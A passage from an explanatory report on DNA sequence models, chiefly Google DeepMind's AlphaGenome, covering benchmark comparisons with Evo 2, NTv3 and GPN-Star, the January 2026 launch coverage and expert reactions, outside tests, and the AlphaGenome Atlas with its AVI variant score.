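choosing the weights w on some genes or stretches of DNA and testing them on others. This can bring out knowledge that a model's own score leaves hidden.

One test used 590,104 mutations in 466 genes, for which a laboratory had measured whether cells still kept an exon. Another tested whether the model could predict the difference between a mutation's effects in K562 cells and in HepG2, a line of liver cancer cells, using mutations that a laboratory had tested in both. A third compared the model's predicted expression for many genes with 51 tissues to find the best match, which guessing would get right 2% of the time. The table shows the results with the fitted sums. The version of Evo 2 here has 20 billion weights, and GitHub's *Evo 2* describes it as performing similarly to the largest version.

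| Model | Learned from laboratory tracks? | Effects on splicing (correlation) | Difference between two cell lines (correlation) | Right tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | No | 0.37 | 0.04 | 22% |
| NTv3, first stage only | No | 0.19 | 0.01 | 8% |
| NTv3, both stages | Yes | 0.56 | 0.26 | 57% |
| AlphaGenome | Yes | 0.65 | 0.40 | 65% |
| Counts of short DNA patterns | No | 0.32 | 0.21 | 8% |

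The second stage of training raised NTv3's correlation on the difference between cell lines from almost zero to 0.26. Before that stage, NTv3 did worse than a crude method that counts short patterns in the DNA, as did Evo 2. The tissue test may somewhat overstate AlphaGenome's performance, because the test's expression measurements come from GTEx, which AlphaGenome also trained on. The cell-line test has no obvious link to AlphaGenome's training data.

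Bjerregaard and colleagues also measured how well the language models predict DNA letters, the task they were trained on. In the DNA used for the cell-line test, Evo 2 predicted 55% of the letters correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing, but its scores for changed letters had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured effects on gene activity. CENO, another language model, was better at predicting letters, with 62% correct, but no better at predicting the effects of changing them, with a correlation of 0.029.

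Even the models trained on laboratory data still need much improvement. On the splicing test, SpliceAI, a model from 2019, scored 0.67, slightly higher than AlphaGenome. When two mutations occur together, the models mostly add up their separate effects. NTv3's predictions for pairs of mutations had a correlation of 0.50 with the measurements, but only 0.05 for the part of the effect that comes from the combination itself. Repeated experiments also agreed only weakly on that part, with a correlation of 0.17.

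### Disease variants, where evolution does better

Despite these results, Ye and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, give a good reason not to write off models that learn only from DNA. Their GPN-Star is also a DNA language model, but it doesn't have to learn which genomes share which sequence, because its input is an alignment that places the human letters beside the matching letters of other species, much like AlphaFold 2's table of related proteins. The model predicts hidden letters from the surrounding DNA and from the other species, taking into account how closely the species are related.

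The Berkeley group also corrected for differences in mutation rate. Some changes arise more often than others, so a letter can look replaceable merely because it mutates often. The group estimated the usual score for each kind of change at sites where natural selection seems to have no effect, then compared each variant's score with the usual score for its kind.

The largest GPN-Star models have 200 million weights, 200 times fewer than the largest Evo 2, and were trained for several days on eight processors. The group made three, one each from alignments of vertebrate, mammal and primate genomes. One test measured how well models separated non-coding variants known to cause disease from variants that are common in the population. The mammal model did best, and Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome did substantially worse. The gap was widest in enhancers far from their genes, where DeepMind acknowledges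 that AlphaGenome is weak.

Using common variants as the harmless group favors GPN-Star. Natural selection has tolerated common variants, so separating them from severe disease variants is close to identifying what evolution has removed. A sequence-to-function model might correctly predict that a common variant raises a gene's expression and score worse as a result. But GPN-Star also won a second test, which does not rely on common variants as the harmless group. This test used non-coding variants linked to 83 traits in the UK Biobank. Variants counted as causal if their estimated probability of being the cause was above 0.9, and as non-causal if it was below 0.01. The sequence-to-function models did moderately well and Evo 2 did poorly.

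Results are more mixed on TraitGym, a public test set described in *Benchmarking DNA Sequence Models for Causal Regulatory Variant Prediction in Human Genetics*. It covers 113 Mendelian traits, which depend mainly on one gene, and 83 complex traits, which depend on many. Models must pick out the causal variants from similar variants that probably have no effect. GPN-MSA, a forerunner of GPN-Star, and CADD, an older program that combines evolutionary and other evidence, did best on Mendelian traits and complex diseases. Enformer and Borzoi did better on complex traits that are not diseases.

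A plausible explanation is that natural selection acts strongly on variants that cause serious disease, which leaves a clear trace in the alignments. A variant that slightly changes a harmless trait may alter gene expression just as much but leave hardly any trace.

The scores are still low. *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome of the Adult Mouse* describes a version of the test in which each causal variant comes with nine others, so guessing would give an auPRC of about 0.10. On neurological traits, Calico's Borzoi scored 0.14 with its human outputs and 0.17 with its mouse outputs. A Borzoi model further trained on data from the mouse brain reached 0.25, but did worse on the test as a whole. Training on the right cell type evidently helps when the trait depends on that cell type.

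The ranking reverses again for predicting a variant's molecular effects. *The DNA dialect*, a review of DNA language models, finds that Enformer, Borzoi and ChromBPNet consistently beat them at predicting effects on gene expression and open chromatin. A doctor examining a patient's rare variants might therefore start with an evolutionary score to see which ones look dangerous. The doctor would then need a sequence-to-function model to find out which gene a variant disturbs and in which tissue. Ye and colleagues tried to make GPN-Star specific to a tissue by keeping only its top variants near genes active there. This helped in most tissues but did not consistently beat the general score.

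The table sets the main models side by side.

| Model | Developer | Type of organisation | Training data | What it predicts | Input | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and Nvidia, with universities | Nonprofit institute and company | 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life | The next DNA letter | Up to 1 Mb | Weights, code and data open, including for companies |
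| GPN-Star | University of California, Berkeley, and partners | University | Aligned genomes of vertebrates, mammals or primates | Hidden DNA letters | Short windows of aligned genomes | Scores for the whole genome public |
| NTv3 | InstaDeep | Company | DNA sequences, then laboratory measurements | Hidden DNA letters and tracks | DNA with some letters hidden | Outside researchers can run it |
| PromoterAI | Illumina | Company | Includes rare promoter variants from people with unusual expression | Rise or fall in a gene's expression | DNA around the start of a gene | Code public, ready-made scores for non-commercial research |
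| Borzoi | Calico | Company owned by Alphabet | Laboratory tracks from human and mouse | RNA coverage and other tracks | 0.5 Mb | Outside researchers can run and retrain it |
| AlphaGenome | Google DeepMind | Company owned by Alphabet | Laboratory tracks from human and mouse | 5,930 human tracks and 1,128 mouse tracks | 1 Mb | Code open, weights for non-commercial use |

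## January 2026: how DeepMind tied AlphaGenome to AlphaFold, and how scientists answered

On 27 January 2026, the day before the AlphaGenome paper appeared in Nature, DeepMind held a press briefing. Pushmeet Kohli, the paper's last author, explained what the model was for and why DeepMind had gone from proteins to DNA.

Kohli leads DeepMind's science unit, which produced both AlphaFold and AlphaGenome. According to Google's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a company profile, the unit also works on materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and Kohli is chief scientist of Google Cloud as well. In Lubroth's *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (2026), an interview from May, Kohli explained how the unit picks its problems. Scientists must broadly agree that solving the problem would transform their field, that someone will eventually solve it, and that this won't happen in the next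 five to ten years. DeepMind takes on the problem if it agrees with the first two points, disagrees with the third, and believes it can solve the problem in a third to a half of the time scientists expect. The unit has started roughly two such projects a year.

### Ingredients and a recipe

The Independent's *Google unveils AI that can predict how DNA mutations cause disease* has the fullest account of Kohli's argument. He told reporters that proteins are only one chapter of the biological story, and that "if proteins are the ingredients of life, then DNA is the recipe". He said the Human Genome Project had produced the Book of Life, but reading it was still hard: "We have the text, but we are still deciphering the semantics." He called the grammar of the genome, meaning what DNA encodes and how that governs life, "the next critical frontier for research".

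The recipe comparison suits non-coding DNA fairly well, because a recipe sets how much of each ingredient to use and when. It suits the coding 2% less well, because that DNA specifies the ingredients themselves. Kohli described the model's job more narrowly to Scientific American, saying a user can ask AlphaGenome, "If you change these words, what would be the effect?" That is accurate as long as "effect" means a change in RNA or chromatin.

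Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Can Read a Million DNA Letters at Once* quotes him making a stronger claim at the same briefing: that AlphaGenome is "our solution to deciphering the complex regulatory code". That is hard to reconcile with "still deciphering", and the model's modest scores on many variant tests support the more cautious phrase.

In February, Kohli repeated the argument in an interview with the Indian news site Moneycontrol. He said the key question now was "to decipher the recipe book of life, our genome". In the long term, he said, DeepMind wants to know what any given change to a person's DNA would do, so that doctors can diagnose diseases and choose treatments more precisely. He also cited AlphaFold as an example of what AI can do for poorer laboratories, since finding one protein's structure used to take years and millions of dollars and now takes "one click". Moneycontrol's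 *AI’s next biological leap could be cracking the genome* (2026) paraphrases Kohli as saying that the genome is AI's next frontier in biology, but his quoted words were that scientists "are yet to really decipher it".

All these statements link the subjects of the two models, proteins and DNA, but none equates the models' accuracy. In DeepMind's more technical announcement of June 2025, Avsec and Latysheva do not mention AlphaFold and present AlphaGenome as an extension of Enformer and a complement to AlphaMissense.

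The two projects share people. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* lists as authors Demis Hassabis, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Andrew Senior, first author of the Nature paper on the first AlphaFold. John Jumper, the other DeepMind laureate, is not an author.

### AlphaFold in the news coverage

Several news outlets made the comparison more directly than Kohli did. The New York Times opened its report with the Nobel Prize and wrote that DeepMind was now "trying to do for DNA what the company did for proteins". Chemistry World's headline was *Google’s AlphaGenome wants to do for DNA what AlphaFold did for proteins*. Scientific American itself called AlphaGenome "a successor of sorts" to AlphaFold.

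Other reports linked AlphaGenome to AlphaFold more loosely, or not at all. The news agency AFP's *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome* (2026), which the Taipei Times also ran, quoted Kohli on the book of life and described AlphaGenome as one part of Google's scientific work, "which also includes AlphaFold". A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline put a sentence about the Nobel Prize directly before Kohli's remark that "we are at the start of a new era of scientific progress". Kohli was talking about AI in science generally, but readers could easily take this as a claim that AlphaGenome was the next prize-winner. The Independent and Gizmodo covered the launch without mentioning AlphaFold.

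Bloomberg Opinion columnist Lisa Jarvis used the comparison to lower expectations. She called AlphaFold DeepMind's most prominent advance by far, then wrote that AlphaGenome "is tackling a far more complicated problem", because a heart cell and a liver cell use the same DNA in very different ways.

### How large an advance?

Most outside scientists journalists interviewed thought AlphaGenome was very well made. Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called it "an engineering marvel" in The New York Times, and Katherine Pollard of the Gladstone Institutes called it "state of the art". Outside scientists disagreed much more about how far it had advanced the field.

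Kristian Helin, who heads the Institute of Cancer Research in London, was among the more enthusiastic scientists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, a collection of comments for journalists, Helin called the model "a major advance in computational genomics" and praised its accuracy on splicing, gene expression and open chromatin. Helin thought it could already change how researchers form hypotheses and choose experiments, but said that its immediate impact might be incremental and its full impact would probably take time to appear, as AlphaFold's had. Biologists started using AlphaFold's structures very quickly, though its effect on new drugs may be slower to appear.

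Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, said AlphaGenome moves the technology "from theoretical interest to practical utility". Goldstone was especially impressed that it can predict gene expression from DNA alone, since expression also depends on environmental factors the model has no data on. Splicing, by contrast, follows fairly rigid rules in the DNA, and Goldstone expected AlphaGenome to replace the older standard splicing tools immediately. DeepMind's own results don't quite support that. AlphaGenome was only 1% better than a specialist model at finding splice sites, and it performed worse than Pangolin in the MFASS experiment.

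Marc Mansour of University College London had spent years working out in the laboratory how mutations near TAL1 cause leukaemia, so he already knew the right answer when DeepMind showed him AlphaGenome's predictions for them. He told The New York Times that he found it "quite mind-blowing". Mansour now uses the model in his cancer research but doesn't accept its results without experiments. He noted that its predictions are less accurate for mutations farther from the gene.

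Other users wanted help with long lists of unexplained variants. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter studies variants linked to obesity and diabetes, many of them in non-coding DNA, and uses AlphaGenome to decide what to test in the lab. Hawkes told the BBC that the model was "a big leap" but had not solved the "dark side of the genome". Omar Abdel-Wahab, a physician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, told Jarvis that doctors who sequence tumours constantly get information they can't use. Abdel-Wahab already relied on SpliceAI and was impressed that AlphaGenome seemed to do better.

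Lluís Montoliu, a geneticist at Spain's National Biotechnology Centre, wrote that Google had surprised scientists with AlphaFold and "now it leaves us speechless again" (Science Media Centre Spain, *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations*, 2026). Montoliu explained that earlier programs usually looked for one kind of regulatory element in a few thousand letters of DNA, while AlphaGenome covers nearly all kinds in a million. This leaves out Enformer and Borzoi, which had already predicted many kinds of genomic track from hundreds of thousands of letters, so AlphaGenome is a much smaller advance over them than over the programs Montoliu described.

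David Kelley of Calico, who helped build the earlier models Basenji and Enformer, told Scientific American that DeepMind had "pushed [the field] forward a little bit" and called AlphaGenome "incremental but real progress". He considered the model's long input one of its major engineering breakthroughs.

Xianghua Li, a lecturer in medical genetics at King's College London, went further and said that on each separate prediction AlphaGenome "performs as well as the best existing tools, but not better". Li saw the main achievement as bringing many predictions together in one system, and thought the model had not revealed anything new about biology. Li's statement fits the near-ties in DeepMind's tests but is too harsh in general, because AlphaGenome was clearly better than Borzoi at predicting eQTL effects and at finding causal variants for open chromatin.

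Mark Gerstein, a computational biologist at Yale, told The New York Times, "This is not AlphaFold, and it's not going to win the Nobel Prize." But he also said he would probably add AlphaGenome to the tools he uses to explore DNA.

### Doubts about the data

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, said of the whole class of models, "I see no value in them at all right now." He thinks their developers trust the training data too much. Biologists have spent 25 years trying to list all the splice sites in the human genome, he said, and still have no "agreed-upon gold-standard set".

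Suppose, for example, that ten of the 100 splice sites on a list are errors. A model that reproduces the whole list would score 100%, while a better model that finds only the 90 real sites would score 90%. Training on the same list would also push a model towards the same errors.

This is a serious objection to tests that use lists of splice sites. It applies much less to experiments such as MFASS, which measured splicing in cells directly, and it doesn't apply to AlphaGenome's results on gene expression and open chromatin, which don't depend on those lists. Salzberg's argument therefore doesn't support the conclusion "no value at all."

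Sandwalk's *Will AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind help us understand the human genome?* (2026), a blog post, raises a related doubt about the other training data. Transcription factors attach to many places in the genome by accident, with no effect on the body, and laboratories record these places along with the ones that matter. The post also shows that the standard catalogue of human genes is still unsettled. The release DeepMind used has 89,581 RNA versions for its 19,411 protein-coding genes, or four or five per gene. A more recent release has 211,446, or about eleven per gene.

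AlphaGenome predicts laboratory measurements from the sequence, whereas the post wrongly assumes that it looks variants up in an annotated reference genome. Part of the criticism still holds, because a model that learns to predict measurements will also learn to predict accidental binding, and its tracks don't show which binding matters. Sandwalk suggests using more than 500,000 human genomes to see where evolution tolerates changes. GPN-Star takes a similar approach with the genomes of other species, which may be one reason it did better at picking out disease variants.

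Koo, who builds such models himself, worried more about the amount of data than its errors. He told Jarvis that DeepMind is "pushing us toward the plateau of what we can achieve with existing data". On this view, a better network trained on the same measurements won't help much, and biologists need to choose new experiments partly for their value as training data.

Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute agreed with Koo. Lehner's institute had tested AlphaGenome on over half a million new experiments and found that it "does indeed perform very well", although his statement includes no scores. But he said most existing biological datasets are too small and poorly standardised for AI. He called generating better data the most important challenge now, and wanted the data and the resulting models to be available to everyone.

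DeepMind did not really dispute this. "We hope researchers will extend it with more data," Kohli told journalists at the launch.

### From a single variant to a patient

Pollard's main reservation was about medicine. AlphaGenome usually predicts the effect of one variant in one standard genome, but two people differ at millions of places. Pollard told The New York Times that predicting what all those differences do together is "a much, much harder problem", and that health care needs a solution to it.

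It is harder because one variant's effect can depend on another. If an enhancer accounts for half of a gene's RNA, and two variants each disable it completely, either variant alone reduces expression from 100 to 50. Someone who scored them separately and combined the results would expect expression to halve twice, to 25. But a person with both variants on the same chromosome would still have 50 from that copy of the gene, because the enhancer can't be disabled twice. A user could run AlphaGenome on a sequence with both changes, but Avsec and Latysheva say that DeepMind has neither designed nor validated the model for personal genomes.

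Rare variants are another point of disagreement. Avsec and Latysheva think AlphaGenome is especially suitable for rare variants with large effects, such as those behind Mendelian diseases. Li lists very rare variants among the remaining problems, for lack of good data. The model can score a variant that no one has ever been found to carry, which an eQTL study can't do, but without carriers or experiments there is little to check the score against. The GPN-Star results described earlier support Li's view, since AlphaGenome did much worse than GPN-Star at separating non-coding disease variants from common ones.

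Li also warned that some top-scoring tools overstate the risk of certain variants, and that current models are not reliable enough for patient care. Jarvis, after talking to scientists, suggested treating AlphaGenome as "a filter rather than a finder". It can narrow the list of candidate variants but can't confidently identify the one responsible.

Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, said much the same. He told Scientific American that working out from a genome how a disease will develop is extremely hard, and that AlphaGenome "is not able to magically predict that". He recommended using the model to narrow down the mutations that might be involved. Scientific American adds that AlphaGenome can wrongly predict that a variant has no effect, so narrowing the list this way will sometimes exclude the mutation responsible.

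### Ties to DeepMind

Several of the scientists quoted in the coverage had links to DeepMind or its parent company.

| Scientist | Institution | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| David Kelley | Calico | Alphabet owns Calico, and Kelley built Enformer with some of AlphaGenome's authors |
| Ben Lehner | Wellcome Sanger Institute | Some research funding from DeepMind and a small collaboration |
| Fergal Martin | EMBL-EBI | Collaborates with DeepMind, as does the institute |
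| Marc Mansour | University College London | Endorsed the model in DeepMind's June 2025 announcement |
| Robert Goldstone | Francis Crick Institute | None declared, but DeepMind has a laboratory at the institute |
| Aldo Faisal | Imperial College London | None, apart from possible pension funds |
| Rivka Isaacson | King's College London | None |
| Kristian Helin, Xianghua Li, Lluís Montoliu | Various | No reply when asked |

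The scientists' ties to Alphabet don't match their assessments in any simple way. Kelley, who works for Alphabet's Calico, was among the most restrained, though Calico's Borzoi was also the model that AlphaGenome most often had to beat. Lehner, who has DeepMind funding, combined strong praise with a detailed complaint about the data.

### AlphaFold's four conditions, applied to AlphaGenome

In January 2026 AlphaGenome met the four conditions behind AlphaFold's success only in part.

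AlphaFold has one target, the positions of a protein's atoms. AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 human tracks, each a clear target because it corresponds to a measurement that a laboratory could make. But no track shows whether a variant causes a disease and how, which is what doctors and geneticists most want to know. Kohli told Lubroth that before starting a project, DeepMind has to know which metrics will show progress. It has many metrics for AlphaGenome, but no single one that would show that someone had "deciphered" the genome. Isaacson, a biophysicist, doubts that anyone will ever fully untangle it. The comparison with AlphaFold is weakest here, mostly because of the subject rather than any fault in AlphaGenome.

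An important similarity between AlphaGenome and AlphaFold is that both depend on public data that other scientists spent years collecting. Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models* describes more than a decade of work on GTEx and ENCODE, two of AlphaGenome's main sources. Jarvis points out that neither model would exist without publicly funded data.

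AlphaGenome and AlphaFold learned from data of different quality. When Lubroth asked about simulating whole cells, Kohli said such models are still far off because cells can behave quite differently, whereas a protein measured in Asia, Europe or Africa has roughly the same structure. He thought genomics already had a lot of data, but AlphaGenome's tracks also come from cells, so some of the same variation affects them. AlphaGenome's training data also included no measurements of what variants do, while AlphaFold trained directly on protein structures, which are what it predicts.

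AlphaGenome had no blind contest like CASP. DeepMind selected the 50 tests, ran the competing models and reported the results. Faisal, who works on AI at Imperial College London, would treat those results as "promising rather than final" until more groups reproduce them and there are "robust, pre-specified evaluation panels". Pre-specified tests are chosen before anyone sees how a model does on them, so a developer can't favour the ones its model passes. Kohli told Lubroth that AlphaFold succeeded because of both the Protein Data Bank and CASP, but he credited AlphaGenome's success only to data.

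AlphaFold 2 also had a larger lead over its rivals. In the 2020 contest, its median error was about a third of the runner-up's, and many of its structures were about as accurate as experimental ones. AlphaGenome won most of its tests by much smaller margins, and its scores on variants leave a lot of room for improvement. This difference is probably the best argument for Gerstein's verdict.

AlphaGenome was free for non-commercial research, but users had to request predictions for the variants they cared about. The AlphaFold database, by contrast, already let anyone look up a structure for almost every known protein. DeepMind did not publish a comparable catalogue for DNA until September, when Kohli and Avsec announced AlphaGenome Atlas.

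AlphaGenome also lacked an equivalent of AlphaFold's confidence score. Scientific American reported that DeepMind was working on better ways to show how uncertain the model's predictions are.

Far fewer people had used AlphaGenome than AlphaFold. Kohli said at the launch that about 3,000 scientists in 160 countries had tried AlphaGenome since June 2025. He has put the number of researchers using AlphaFold at 3.3 million, according to Bizz Buzz. AlphaFold had been available for several more years, and every biologist who works with a protein may want its structure, so the gap is weak evidence about the models' quality. Reports conflict on how heavily scientists used AlphaGenome. The Independent reports that Kohli counted one million requests in all, while SiliconANGLE reports about one million a day.

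## February to September 2026: outside tests and the catalogue of nine billion variants

Faisal wanted other groups to test AlphaGenome before anyone treated its results as final. A few researchers had done so before the Nature paper came out, and more followed in 2026. They had far fewer resources than DeepMind but tested the model on two of its known weak points, the genomes of real people and enhancers far from their genes. In September, DeepMind ran the model on every possible single-letter change in the human genome and put the results online.

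### Real people's genomes

The 2023 studies had found that Enformer and similar models could barely predict which of two people expresses a gene more. DeepMind had not designed AlphaGenome to fix this, but *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) found that the model did somewhat better.

Shen, who works at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, chose 300 genes and used DNA and RNA data from 953 GTEx donors. Shen ran AlphaGenome and Enformer on each donor's DNA in the same way as the 2023 studies, adding a small program to Enformer so that it could produce results for GTEx's tissues. Shen also trained two standard statistical methods on the donors' own data, one gene at a time. Elastic Net adds up a fixed effect for each variant, while Random Forest can also learn that one variant matters only when another is present.

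The test measured the correlation between predicted and actual expression across the donors for each gene in each tissue. The correlation was positive in 2,459 of 3,430 gene-tissue pairs (72%) with AlphaGenome and in 1,557 (45%) with Enformer, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. For the gene CUTALP in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. Such reversals were rare, and the median correlation rose by only 0.07.

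Elastic Net and Random Forest still did better than AlphaGenome overall, although AlphaGenome significantly beat Elastic Net in 218 cases and Random Forest in 63. Shen also picked equal numbers of genes from ten levels of predictability, so the sample probably contains a higher share of easily predicted genes than the genome as a whole.

The gene ABI3 is one case where AlphaGenome succeeded. In connective-tissue cells, AlphaGenome and Random Forest both reached a correlation of about 0.45. Both correctly divided the donors into a high and a low group, mostly because of the same variant, a change from C to T. Within each group, the two methods' predictions had little relation to each other, and the methods identified different additional variants as important. AlphaGenome seems able to find one strong variant near a gene, which is much easier than adding up the effects of many weak ones.

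### Reporter assays and distant enhancers

In a reporter assay, researchers copy a control element such as an enhancer, place it next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and put both into cells. They can then change each letter of the element in turn and measure how the gene's activity changes. In 2019 a team led by Martin Kircher did this for 20 elements involved in disease.

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint by a researcher with no ties to DeepMind, compared AlphaGenome's predictions with these measurements for 20,549 variants in 15 of the elements. For each element, it calculated the ratio of the spread in predicted effects to the spread in measured effects, which would be 1 if the model's scale were right. The table shows this ratio for seven of the elements, along with the rank correlation,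 which depends only on how well the model orders the variants.

| Gene | Distance from the gene's start | Predicted spread / measured spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBB | 47 letters | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| TERT | 65 letters | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| LDLR | 79 letters | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| IRF6 | 9.9 kb | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| TCF7L2 | 48 kb | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| SORT1 | 123 kb | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| MYC | 335 kb | 0.20 | 0.13 |

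Close to a gene, AlphaGenome often exaggerates the differences between variants. At the SORT1 enhancer, it predicts almost no differences at all.

The preprint attributes this to a fault in the model's scale, but the experiment probably accounts for part of it. A reporter assay puts the enhancer right beside the measured gene, whereas AlphaGenome predicts the effect on the natural gene, which may have several other enhancers. If an enhancer supplies 10% of a gene's RNA and a variant halves the enhancer's output, expression would fall by about half in the assay, a score of ln(0.5) = −0.69. The natural gene's expression would fall by only 5%, a score of ln(0.95) = −0.05. Even a perfect model's prediction would then be only about 0.07 times the measured score.

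This can't explain why the variants are also ranked in the wrong order. The median rank correlation is about 0.4 for the eight elements within 500 letters of their gene and 0.13 for the seven farther away. DeepMind had acknowledged trouble with DNA more than 100 kb from its gene, but in this small sample the predictions are already poor at 10 kb.

The preprint also counts one result near a gene as a failure. A mutation called C228T, which switches on the gene TERT in many cancers, had the strongest effect of the 777 variants that Kircher's team measured in that element in brain tumour cells. AlphaGenome predicted the direction of the effect correctly but ranked the mutation 14th. That is still in the top 2%, so a researcher who tested the model's top 20 variants in the laboratory would have found it.

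The differences in scale are a bigger problem when users compare variants from different places. When the preprint pooled all 15 elements and ranked the variants by raw score, the AUC for finding those with a measurable effect was 0.56, barely above guessing. A member of DeepMind's team told users in an online forum, "We do not have a recommended cutoff", and added that the right approach might differ between kinds of variant. Researchers therefore set their own. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, for example, kept only predictions more extreme than those for 99% of common variants. This kind of ranking makes different tracks comparable, but it doesn't correct for distance.

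Long input does seem to help in other ways. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) compares larger models' predictions of variant effects with those of a set of models for individual transcription factors, built on a DNA language model called DNABERT. On the 52 factors both could handle, AlphaGenome had a mean AUC of 0.728 and the DNABERT models 0.661. When factors with fewer than 200 positive examples were left out, AlphaGenome's lead shrank to 0.028, a difference that could be due to chance. AlphaGenome also did significantly better with its full 1 Mb of input than with 16 kb.

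On splicing, the tests by Bjerregaard and colleagues described earlier, in which SpliceAI came out slightly ahead, agree with DeepMind's own near-ties.

The Wellcome Sanger Institute's test, with over half a million experiments, would outweigh all of these. But in his statement, collected by the Science Media Centre, Ben Lehner does not specify what the experiments measured or which other models the institute tried. "Very well" could therefore mean that AlphaGenome clearly beat Borzoi or that it tied with it.

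Other groups have used AlphaGenome on a single gene as one piece of evidence among several, and they have to choose the cell type themselves. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* examined the gene that determines whether a person's blood group is positive or negative, and used the tracks for K562 cells because those cells express it. *Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* examined a mutation eight letters before an exon and averaged the predictions over many kidney tracks. Choosing tracks this way works when doctors know which organ is ill and DeepMind had data from it.

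### What the Atlas contains

On 8 September 2026 DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of precomputed predictions. Each of the roughly 3 billion letters in the reference genome can change into three others, which gives about 9 billion possible single-letter variants. DeepMind also included more than 100 million short insertions and deletions that other projects had found in people. It could not include every possible insertion, because the number of possibilities quadruples with each added letter.

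Each variant has about 27,000 predictions on average, according to *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions* (Kahn, 2026), which took the figure from the paper on the Atlas. Switzerland Omics (2026), a geneticist's close reading of the paper on a blog, gives a figure of about 15,000 without an extra set of scores for the more active version of the sequence. At 27,000 predictions each, 9 billion variants have about 240 trillion numbers. The dataset takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), or roughly four bytes per number.

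Few laboratories could store that much, so most people will look up variants on the website or download a summary. The file with one overall score for every single-letter variant is 88.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard disk. A separate 20.6-gigabyte file contains only the splicing scores.

The Atlas also lists more than 2,500 short DNA patterns that recur in the model's predictions, and where they occur in the genome. Many are probably binding sites for transcription factors. Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute, who worked with DeepMind, used the patterns to distinguish factors that only open up the DNA from those that also switch genes on. Zeitlinger told Kahn that four decades of experiments had confirmed only a tiny share of the patterns the model predicts. DeepMind's collaborators tested three factors in the laboratory and found them attached at predicted sites.

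### How the AVI score works

Nobody can read 27,000 predictions for each of thousands of variants. DeepMind therefore created the AVI score, short for AlphaGenome Variant Impact, which reduces them to a single number. DeepMind's announcement describes it as a combination of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, the earlier model for changes to proteins. It has other ingredients too. Switzerland Omics lists 18 inputs:

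- ten summaries of AlphaGenome's predictions, one for each kind of measurement, such as open chromatin, RNA or splicing
- the AlphaMissense score
- three markers for changes that damage a protein's instructions in obvious ways, for example by ending the chain too early
- two measures of how little a letter has changed during evolution
- two markers that identify insertions and deletions

DeepMind trained a small neural network to combine them, using variants from gnomAD, a public collection of human genomes. DeepMind labelled a variant as impactful if its frequency was below 0.1% in every ancestry group, and as neutral otherwise. These labels are as crude as the ones AlphaMissense learned from, but a model can still learn from them if the rare group contains a higher proportion of harmful variants.

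Like GPN-Star's developers, DeepMind corrected for differences in mutation rate. It balanced the two groups so that each contained the same kinds of letter change with the same neighbouring letters.

The network gives each input two weights. One is the same for all variants, and the other depends on the particular combination of evidence. In simplified form,

raw score = Σ (general weight + weight for this variant) × input

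plus a constant. The table works this out for an invented variant.

| Input | Value | General weight | Weight for this variant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Gene expression | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Conservation in evolution | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AlphaMissense | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.2, and splicing accounts for 2.4 of that, or 75%. The Atlas uses a more elaborate method to give a similar breakdown for every real variant, so a user can see why a variant scores high. The published score averages the outputs of six such networks.

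DeepMind then converts the raw score into a rank among all single-letter variants:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of variants that score at least as high)

| AVI score | Share of variants | Number of variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10 | 900 million |
| 20 or more | 1 in 100 | 90 million |
| 30 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 9 million |
| 40 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 900,000 |

Nine million variants reach a score of 30, so such a score is less exceptional than it sounds. The score also does not directly measure the risk of disease. University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* explains that the higher the number, the more likely the variant is to cause disease, which may be true on average. But a score of 20 means that 99% of possible variants score lower, not that the variant has a 99% chance of causing disease.

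The AVI score partly addresses the complaint that AlphaGenome's raw scores have no common scale. It could also reduce the problem with distant enhancers. In the reporter-assay preprint, the model's predicted effects on RNA shrank about 25-fold between a gene's start and 100 kb away, but its predicted effects on open chromatin shrank only about twofold. A variant in a distant enhancer could still get a high AVI score from its predicted effect on chromatin, or because evolution has preserved that DNA letter. The user would know that the variant might matter but not which gene it affects.

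A variant's AVI score also doesn't show which transcription factors the variant disturbs. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that investigates this. The developers looked up one variant in the Atlas and found a high AVI score, but they did not let the system use the score in its decisions because it is the same for every transcription factor. They also looked up the separate tracks for two transcription factors, found that the predictions depended heavily on cell type, and left those out of the decisions too.

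### Tests against known variants

DeepMind tested the AVI score on variants from ClinVar. Agentpedia's guide to the Atlas gives these auPRC figures from the paper.

| Where the variant is | AVI | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that the cell cuts out of the RNA | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| Coding DNA, with no change of amino acid | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
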